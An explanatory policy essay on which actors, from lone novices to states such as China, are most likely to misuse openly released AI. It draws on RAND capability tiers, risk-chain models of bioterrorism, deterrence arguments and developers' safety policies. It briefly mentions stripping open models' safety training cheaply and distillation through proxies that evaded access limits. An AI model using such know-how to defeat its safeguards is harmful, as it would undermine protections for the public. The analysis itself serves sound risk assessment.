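# State actors, the Chinese government and the misuse of openly released AI capabilities

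## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI developers test their models before release and now sometimes find abilities that could do serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer then has to decide who may use the model and how much to tell the public about it, and these decisions depend largely on who it fears will misuse the model. American companies and officials often cite rival governments, especially China's, as their reason for restricting a model or saying little about it. But terrorists, criminals, lone individuals and a country's own authorities can also misuse AI, and a precaution that stops one of them may not stop another.

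Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, faced this decision in April 2026. It had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. It published technical details of only some of the flaws.

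A Chinese developer made a similar choice in December 2026. MiniMax describes its new M4 model as the leader among Chinese and open models on most of the tasks it tried. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and could attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax delayed the release of the model's parameters and cut some capabilities from the public version, reserving them for a limited group of compliant research institutions inside China. To people in the other country, either decision could look like the threat itself, because a foreign company holds a dangerous capability and shares it only with those it trusts.

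### Weights, access and details

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can adapt such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

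Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or restore the safeguards that users remove. *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

A hosted model stays on the developer's or a provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore update safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke their access or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). It can also restrict access as narrowly as it likes, even to a handful of partners.

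Developers can release information without releasing a model. They might announce that a capability exists, describe a flaw that a model found, or explain a training technique. An announcement reveals the least, though it does tell rivals that the capability is possible. A full description of an unrepaired flaw may be enough for a skilled reader to mount an attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that some of the most valuable techniques are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

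A developer can decide separately whether to release a model and what related information to publish. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but published some details of what it had found. Other developers publish model weights but say little about how they trained the models.

### Four routes by which a state could gain

Downloading open weights is the simplest way for a government to obtain AI capabilities, since its engineers can do so like anybody else. Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

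A state might also gain by publishing models itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models in the American economy, calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American networks. This is one government's interpretation of a rival's motives, and ordinary commercial ambition would lead to much the same behaviour. The committee attributes the models' popularity in the United States to their cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best models.

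Hosted access helps a state in two ways. First, its operatives can use the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI companies' security analyses indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Second, developers can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In a joint advisory on distillation, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly got around geographic restrictions through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies.

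The three agencies write that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is much weaker than direction. A company becomes a state actor when it works on a government's behalf, and the phrase leaves open whether these companies did. The Chinese state may still benefit, because it can use stronger domestic models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing has warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

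The more AI resources a state already has, the more published methods help it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. An adversary who had learned it before publication would have gained a way to improve every language model it could train from then on, but not a working model. Using such a technique takes computing power, data and engineers, so a country with a large AI industry gets far more from it than a terrorist cell would, although the cell could sell it to others.

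Theft bypasses the developer's decision. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they condense all the data, computing power and research that went into training. A thief needs only the hardware to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal. Thieves can also take methods. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. China also worries about theft from its own companies. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that China has considered such a law and that officials have met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access.

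Theft matters for judging the other routes. If a company withholds its weights but guards them badly, capable attackers can still steal them, and states are the most capable attackers.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and comparing its results with those of a similar group without access. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only an internet search. The trial doesn't show how much experts would gain, which might be much less, or how much the models would help with laboratory work.

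Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical biology. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which anyone could already download, did about as well. A novice might therefore have got considerable uplift from gpt-oss even though its release added little risk, because similar help was available elsewhere. According to Zhang, OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

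The result depends on the baseline, which changes over time. In 2024 NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That is no longer a safe assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large change that no single release appears to have caused.

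Marginal risk also differs between actors. For cyberattacks, NTIA thought it probably varied with the attacker's existing skill. Any estimate therefore has to take into account who the attacker is.

### Classes of threat actor

In their published safety policies, developers describe the people they fear with very uneven precision, from "terrorists" to a student with a stated budget. RAND's five "operational capacity" tiers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 study, are more exact and rank operations by the people, time and money behind them.

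| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
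| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with privileged access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
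| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Each tier includes the abilities of those below it. The tiers describe operations rather than actors, so one government can run both cheap opportunistic intrusions and OC5 campaigns. Leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely mount OC5 operations. China is one of several states with large cyber forces. RAND cites a US budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million, and an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

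RAND designed the scale to measure the ability to steal weights, and it fits other kinds of misuse imperfectly. A criminal syndicate in OC3 may have excellent hackers but nobody who can grow a virus. Zhang proposes scoring actors separately on six attributes, which distinguish knowledge of the relevant field from technical skill, money and time. The tiers also mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, but a government with legal authority over a developer may not need to steal anything. RAND acknowledges that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

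### What "top concern" can mean

People who call an actor the top concern may mean that it is the most likely to misuse AI. That likelihood depends partly on how many attackers there are. Suppose a single amateur attempt has a one per cent chance of success. If 100 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A large number of weak attackers can therefore be more likely to cause harm than one strong attacker who seldom acts.

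They may instead mean the actor able to do the most harm. A leading state is an obvious candidate, given its OC5 resources. But an actor able to do harm may not intend to, and a state has more to lose from retaliation than an anonymous criminal does.

A third meaning is the actor who gains most from a release, which depends on how gain is measured. Suppose a new model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 1 to 5 per cent, and a state laboratory's from 90 to 95 per cent. The novice's chance has grown fivefold, but the laboratory's has risen by more percentage points. The answer also depends on what the developer releases. People who lack experts gain most from weights with expert advice built in, whereas a new training method is most useful to actors who can afford to train models.

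Finally, the top concern may be the actor whom withholding weights would best stop, which depends on the actor's alternatives. Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, says that the low- and medium-resourced actors likely to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the OC3 level. Withholding the weights could stop these actors, at least until somebody else publishes a comparable model. A leading state could steal the weights or develop an equivalent model, so withholding may only delay it. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

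A state could therefore be the most dangerous actor and among the hardest to stop by withholding a capability, while a novice could be the reverse. Each meaning requires different evidence. Counts of recorded incidents help show who is most likely to misuse AI, though they omit undetected misuse. Budgets and past operations indicate who could do the most harm, and uplift trials indicate who gains. Whom withholding would stop depends on how soon each actor could get the same capability another way.

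## Theoretical models of which actors are most dangerous

Intuition is unreliable for judging whether a few capable attackers are more dangerous than thousands of weak ones. The models that address this question most directly come from biosecurity, where attacks have been too rare for anyone to rank the actors by counting incidents. The same calculations would apply to other kinds of attack, with different numbers.

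### The risk chain

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) asks whether the many actors with few resources or the few with great resources pose the larger biological risk. It models an attack as a chain of N steps from the intention to do harm to the harmful event, where failure at any step ends the attempt. If the chance of passing each step is p, the chance of completing the chain is pᴺ.

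The value of p depends on the actor's power, meaning roughly its resources and abilities. It follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve that is close to zero for very weak actors, rises steeply over a middle range, and levels off near one. Power in the model follows a power law, as personal fortunes do, so weak actors such as hobbyists are extremely common and powerful ones such as governments are very rare.

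The likely source of an event depends on the number of actors at each level of power, multiplied by their chance of completing the chain of steps that leads to it. More powerful actors are fewer but more likely to succeed, so the product can peak at an intermediate level of power. Each extra step multiplies an actor's chance of success by p, the chance of completing one step. Since p is lower for weak actors, an extra step reduces their chance of success by a much larger proportion and moves the peak towards stronger actors.

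A simple pair of curves shows how far the peak can move. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of actors with power x is proportional to 1/x², so actors with ten times the power are a hundred times rarer. Let the chance of passing each step be p = x/(1 + x), which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of power. The number of actors multiplied by their chance of passing all N steps then peaks where p = 1 − 2/N. With 20 steps, the peak is at actors with a 90 per cent chance of passing each step. With four steps it is at actors with a 50 per cent chance, and with two or fewer the product is highest for the weakest actors.

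In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps needed to cause an event falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint on every actor. These results concern who probably caused an event if one has happened, not how likely one is to happen.

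### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 lone actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing any given step, and five states each have a 0.9 chance. If everyone tries once and must pass N steps, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1ᴺ for the lone actors and 5 × 0.9ᴺ for the states. The last column shows the result if states are 100 times less likely to try.

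| Steps | 10,000 lone actors | Five states | Five states, 100 times less likely to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.1 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.027 |

If lone actors and states are equally willing to try, lone actors are more dangerous at three steps or fewer and states are more dangerous at four or more. If states are 100 times less likely to try, the crossover moves to between five and six steps. The shift is small because each step changes the ratio between the two groups ninefold, so two extra steps nearly offset a hundredfold difference in willingness.

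If the attack has four steps and an AI model does one of them for anyone who asks, the lone actors' expected successes rise from 1 to 10, and the states' from 3.3 to 3.6. The most likely attacker is now a lone actor, and lone actors account for nearly all of the increase.

AI might also make steps easier without removing any. If it raised lone actors' chance of success at every step from 0.1 to 0.3 and didn't help states, lone actors would have more expected successes than states on chains of up to six steps. On a six-step chain, their expected successes would rise from 0.01 to about 7. States have little to gain in this example because their chance of success at each step is already near the maximum, but a state that found one step very hard could gain a good deal from help with it.

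Which steps the AI makes easier matters as much as how many. Suppose a lone actor must complete four steps, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of three and a 1 in 10,000 chance at the other. The 10,000 lone actors would then average about 0.7 successes in total. Making the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 1, whereas making success at the hard step ten times more likely would raise it to about 7. A trial showing that a model helps novices a great deal with some task can therefore reveal little about the danger, if that task was not the obstacle.

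### Montague's single hard step

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biological weapons have one step that is far harder than the rest. Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but the two papers are closer than his account suggests. Sandberg and Nelson had themselves noted that one much harder step might change their conclusion. Montague also describes them as having found that weak actors, as a class, make up most of the danger, but in their own summary, they conclude that powerful actors are the likely source and that weak ones overtake them only as the chain of steps gets shorter.

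Montague's argument is about engineered organisms that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an organism would have to spread by itself and be unfamiliar to defenders, and its makers would have to develop it through repeated design and testing, like any other technology. He contends that how an organism spreads depends overwhelmingly on the world around it, so nobody can work it out from the design alone. The developers would have to observe how it spreads after each change, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. He estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. Using a familiar pathogen would avoid the problem, but defenders already know how to recognise and treat those.

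On this view, even a very intelligent AI system would not remove the obstacle, because the attacker lacks data about the outside world. Individuals and very small groups lack the resources for the work. States have the resources but mostly avoid these weapons, since they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice. Montague's examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the Rajneeshpuram commune in Oregon. He concludes that governments should put less effort into controlling access to biological tools and more into intelligence work that could detect a large secret programme.

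If Montague is right, keeping an AI model away from novices does little to prevent this kind of catastrophe. But his argument depends on an enormous multiplier that is his own judgement, and he offers the model because empirical data are lacking. The argument also covers only the extreme case. An attack with a known agent could kill many people without requiring the step Montague considers hard, and he exempts agriculture, where he expects the obstacle to be much lower.

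Another difficulty is that Montague counts the weapon's developer as the actor, even if somebody else uses the weapon. A small group that stole a finished weapon, or received one from a government, would skip the hard step of developing it.

The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* reaches the opposite conclusion, assigning most of the risk to non-state actors. Its author thinks that past bioterrorism was rare and feeble mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if AI made the means widely available, but warns against taking the estimates too literally. Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model, has since shifted her emphasis away from lone actors. In a 2026 TIME article with Rebecca Hersman, she said that work on AI and weapons was "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and had left threats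 from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Much of this disagreement is about whether there is a hard step that AI cannot remove, and the models assume an answer to that question.

### Independence and severity

Multiplying the chances of passing each step is correct only if the steps are independent for actors of a given power. Group averages can hide differences between actors that violate this assumption. If ten of the 10,000 lone actors in the worked example were as capable as a state at every step, the lone actors who completed the chain would be expected to outnumber the states that did, whatever its length. The power law in Sandberg and Nelson's model solves part of this problem by letting power vary continuously, but it must accurately describe the rare, exceptional individuals about whom least is known.

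The formula also assumes that an actor gets only one try at each step. An actor with a 0.1 chance of completing a step on each try has about a 52 per cent chance of completing it within seven tries. This probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological ones, because a failed intrusion often wastes only some of the attacker's time, while a failed laboratory project uses up money and materials and may attract attention. However, a covert state programme has to stop its own staff from talking freely, which can slow every step, so a 0.9 chance at each step may overestimate what governments can do.

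Sandberg and Nelson compare who is likely to cause an event, which treats all events as equally bad. In the example, three steps give lone actors 10 successes and states 3.6. If a state's attack did ten times as much damage, states would account for more of the expected harm, by 36 units to 10. If a state's attack instead did 100 times the damage of a lone actor's, but states were 100 times less likely to try, the two adjustments would cancel and the crossover would return to between three and four steps. Anyone who uses such a model to rank actors by expected harm is therefore assuming something about the ratio of intent to severity, whether or not they say so.

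### Intent

Intent is harder to estimate than ability, and actors often have one without the other. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recounts that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a fatwa approving the use of weapons of mass destruction on large numbers of American civilians. No attack on that scale followed. Bergen calls the record of fears about such attacks a "history of hype", but allows that the future could be dystopian.

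The most detailed attempt to put numbers on intent is by Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti's model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom defences would still stop
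- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try in a given year, compared with about 0.03 in every million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

Righetti then supposes that AI systems become able to coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. In his model, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less inclined to try. His 90 per cent range for the 1.05 per cent estimate runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent.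 Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model. With the same AI help, their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

Agreement among reviewers gives some reassurance that the inputs are not eccentric, but the reviewers were all judging something that has never happened. Righetti also says that state misuse needs a separate analysis. His figures show how AI might change the danger from lone actors, but there are no comparable figures for governments.

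Past behaviour may also be a poor guide to who will attempt an attack. The essay *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* points out that most terrorists have used fear as a political tool, whereas a future attacker might want to wipe out humanity. Political terrorists have reasons to hold back, such as keeping their supporters, that would not restrain such a person. Very few people may want this, but more of them could act on it as the required skill falls.

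States have a mixed record on biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that Germany used them against animals in the First World War and that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China in the Second. The Soviet programme later developed agents with greater virulence and resistance to treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a biological weapon that threatened humanity's existence. In April 2025 the US government stated that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Montague's claim that states broadly avoid these weapons fairly describes most governments, but one or two exceptions can substantially change the results of a model with only five states.

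### Why threats might stop states but not terrorists

Deterrence is a common explanation for states' restraint. In a simple model, an attack is worth making if the attacker's gain exceeds q × C, where q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and C is the harm that retaliation would do to the attacker. C can be very large for a government, which has territory, an economy and leaders who want to keep power, but it may be close to zero for a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

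*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. The essay introduces *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper Dan Hendrycks published the same year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The three expect that if a state were about to gain decisive superiority through AI, its rivals would be alarmed enough to sabotage its projects. They call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Powerful nations can restrain one another in this and other ways, but Hendrycks writes that "nonstate actors cannot be subject to robust deterrence".

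The three authors therefore rely mainly on deterrence by threat between great powers and on denial against terrorists. Denial means tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and blocking malicious requests to AI systems. Hendrycks argues that securing AI companies against a superpower is far harder than securing them against terrorists and insiders, and arguably much less important. He also expects rival governments to cooperate on denial, since each benefits if the others keep advanced chips away from terrorists. An American company that kept its weights secret mainly because of China would be using denial against a country that, on this argument, should be handled largely through deterrence.

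Biosecurity specialists draw a similar division by asking which actors can be stopped by denying them materials or knowledge. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, notes that many states have ample money and that much legitimate research has military uses. This makes it hard to keep states from gaining a bioweapons capability by controlling materials or knowledge, so the collection focuses on their incentives. A paper by Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, which NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* summarises, also separates the approaches for state and non-state actors and recommends shaping states' intentions.

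### Replies to the deterrence argument

The threat of sabotage is meant to stop states from seeking dominance through superintelligence, which is a much narrower aim than preventing misuse in general. A government that uses a downloaded model to break into foreign computer networks does not threaten its rivals' survival, so they are unlikely to bomb its data centres in response. Deterrence may therefore prevent the most serious acts by states but not many of the smaller ones.

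Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would reliably deter even the gravest dangers. Readers who commented on Hendrycks's essay objected that nuclear retaliation is close to certain, whereas a state could bury or disperse its data centres, and outsiders might not be able to tell when a project had become dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the grounds for each claim in the argument, including the claim that states would go as far as striking a rival's computing or energy infrastructure. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics that capable nations would probably threaten such sabotage, and argues that the right measures could stabilise the stand-off. No state has yet tested the theory by attacking a rival's AI project.

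Covert use weakens deterrence by lowering q. An attacker may reasonably expect to escape retaliation if the victim cannot establish who was responsible, or can do so only after months of investigation. A deliberate disease outbreak might look natural, and hackers can route an intrusion through other countries. But secrecy may also make an operation slower and more likely to fail.

A state can also act through proxies. CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, included proxies backed by adversarial states in a discussion of biological threats. Such a proxy combines a government's resources with a terrorist group's deniability. It also undermines the risk chain, because the sponsor can complete the difficult early steps and leave only the last one to the group. Sponsors do have reason to be cautious, because they cannot control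 how the group uses a weapon once they hand it over, and investigators may still trace it back to them.

Accidents are the most serious gap, since deterrence only affects deliberate decisions. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80 per cent of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release, and puts deliberate use in the same class as the intentional use of nuclear weapons. The percentage is a personal estimate, but the reasoning is hard to dismiss, because such programmes have had many accidents and the Soviet Union did work on genetically engineered smallpox, which could have spread back to its own people. The hundredfold reduction for reluctance in the worked example would not apply to a leak from an existing programme.

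Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that the logic of deterrence could give states an incentive to build extremely destructive biological weapons, particularly in unstable political conditions or if the treaty banning such weapons breaks down. A state that built one only to deter others would still risk an accident.

The argument's other claim, that threats cannot stop terrorists, is also too simple. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes terrorist groups as often conservative organisations that prefer cheap and reliable methods. A failed operation can expose their networks, deprive them of safe havens and provoke retaliation from states, so a group that holds territory or depends on public support has something to lose. The claim fits a lone individual who wants to die much better than it fits the kind of organisation that worries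 Montague.

Threats between governments also do not protect people from their own government's misuse of AI. Foreign powers seldom retaliate on behalf of another country's citizens, so q is low. The chain is also short, because the government already holds the records, commands the police and has legal power over the companies that run the models.

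## Which actors developers, governments and researchers name

People who disagree about which actor is the greatest threat often have different harms in mind. In their safety policies, AI companies mostly describe people who might build a weapon or break into computers. People who fear China most are usually thinking of a government that uses AI to control its own population or dominate other countries.

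### Attackers in the companies' safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Zhang examined the policies of the twelve developers that the research group METR listed as having published one by 21 April 2026. Zhang copied every phrase in each policy that described who might misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or for cyberattacks. The table condenses the phrases from eight of the policies.

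| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; small teams; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
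| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of highly skilled people | No attacker, only a comparison with what expert teams could find in a month or more |
| Microsoft | People ranging from those with a science education to experts with doctorates | Low-skilled actors up to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
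| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training; experts; "non-state actors"; terrorists | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker of either kind. Anthropic and xAI described none for cyberattacks, and Meta gave only its comparison with expert teams, so six of the twelve companies left the cyberattacker undefined. Because nearly all of the policies set thresholds for both kinds of harm, several companies have set a threshold without saying whose attack they want to prevent.

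Google DeepMind was the only company to mention governments as attackers, and it did so only when discussing cyberattacks. The phrase it used in its September 2025 policy, "well-resourced state actors", may refer to governments that might steal a model rather than governments using one that Google has released. The policy's remarks about weapons, on the same page, are partly about who might steal a model.

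Anthropic's policy of April 2026 does not use the word "states", but some of its descriptions could apply to them. It gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of those who might seek novel weapons, and refers elsewhere to strong actors "not bound by a credible governance regime". The first description would fit a government laboratory, but also a wealthy cult that had hired scientists. Anthropic was evidently thinking about states, because in February it had said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

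Zhang's main criticism is that vague descriptions make test results hard to interpret. If a model completes a step of an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with the resources for five attempts has about a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while one with the resources for 100 is almost certain to succeed. A tester has to decide how many attempts to allow before judging whether the model is dangerous, and "well-resourced" does not specify a number. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all write that their tests should reflect the resources of real attackers, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests do unless the companies specify those resources.

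The survey covers the wording of the companies' policies, not their testing, and a company may test a model against attackers that its policy doesn't describe. Companies also revise these documents often, so the survey reflects their wording only as of April 2026.

### What open-weight developers have published

Zhang observes that the companies most exposed to misuse after release have published the least about it. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release the weights of major models, have largely not said which attackers they consider. Some companies in the survey, including Meta and OpenAI, also release weights, but most of the detailed descriptions come from developers that mainly offer hosted models and can still cut off a user they did not anticipate.

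A Chinese document has since filled part of the gap. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential users of a model into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who run models as they find them and rely on published tricks to get around safeguards
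- skilled developers, who can modify a model with public tools and a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain a model more thoroughly and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's own

The tiers name no government, although many governments would belong in the top one. Unlike RAND's, they measure what people can do to a model, not what they can do with it, so an experienced virologist who cannot write code would count as an ordinary user.

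Tse and colleagues stress that the tiers interact, since a weak actor may benefit from a strong one's work without any contact between them. A professional team, for example, can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and setting a lower threshold for concern than for a hosted model. They still expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open models, because running and modifying those models takes a lot of computing power.

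The document is guidance for developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to anything. But it gives open-weight developers a vocabulary that, according to Zhang, they lacked in April.

### The case for putting China first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks the actors he fears "in order of severity" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He distinguishes individuals or small groups using AI to cause destruction from established actors using it to seize or keep power. Amodei is probably "substantially" more worried about the second kind of misuse, and his ranking covers only that. He judges actors by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression.

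Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party first. He writes that China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used to repress the Uyghurs. No other country combines these features to the same degree.

Democracies with strong AI industries come second. Amodei wants them to have AI-powered military and intelligence tools to resist autocracies, but fears they could turn those tools on their own citizens. Democratic safeguards work partly because abuses require many people to cooperate, and AI tools need very few operators. He adds that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

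Other non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third. They cannot develop the best models themselves, but they could seize the data centres and use the models running there. AI companies come fourth. They have expertise, computing power and daily contact with many millions of people, whom they could manipulate, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies as a risk when he heads one.

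He argues that autonomous weapons would make repression easier because they would not refuse orders, as the people today's autocrats rely on sometimes do. A government could also use AI to read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, to change people's beliefs over months or years through personalised propaganda, and to plan its strategy.

The argument about other countries depends on how fast a lead can grow. If each generation of AI helps build the next, the leading country may pull further ahead until the others cannot defend themselves. Amodei also trusts deterrence less than Hendrycks does, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never present a clear moment to retaliate.

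Amodei makes a serious case for worrying about the Chinese government as a developer and owner of powerful AI. His case is much weaker as evidence that China is the main danger when a company publishes a model or describes what one can do. The measure he considers most important, ending sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China, limits what the country can build for itself. Somebody could accept his whole ranking and still think that criminals are the most likely to misuse a particular open-weight release. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from restrictions on them, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

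### Autocracy, aggression and misuse at home

One objection to the ranking is that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, not other countries. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. That would be a grave harm, but it would not by itself make China a threat to Americans or Europeans. To show such a threat, he would need evidence of what the Chinese government intends to do abroad, which none of his three criteria measures. A ranking based on the use of military force abroad in recent decades would not clearly put China above the United States.

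The objection is also practical, because American companies and officials who treat China as the chief enemy may encourage the military AI programme they fear. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, steps that one country considers defensive can look aggressive to another, which then arms itself in response.

Amodei could reply that intentions change, and that a country with an overwhelming lead could be dangerous later even if it is not aggressive today. This is a reasonable argument for preventing any single government from gaining such a lead, including the United States, which by Amodei's own account is ahead. The argument applies more strongly to China if one thinks that elections, courts and a free press make a government less likely to abuse its power, though that difference shrinks as those checks weaken.

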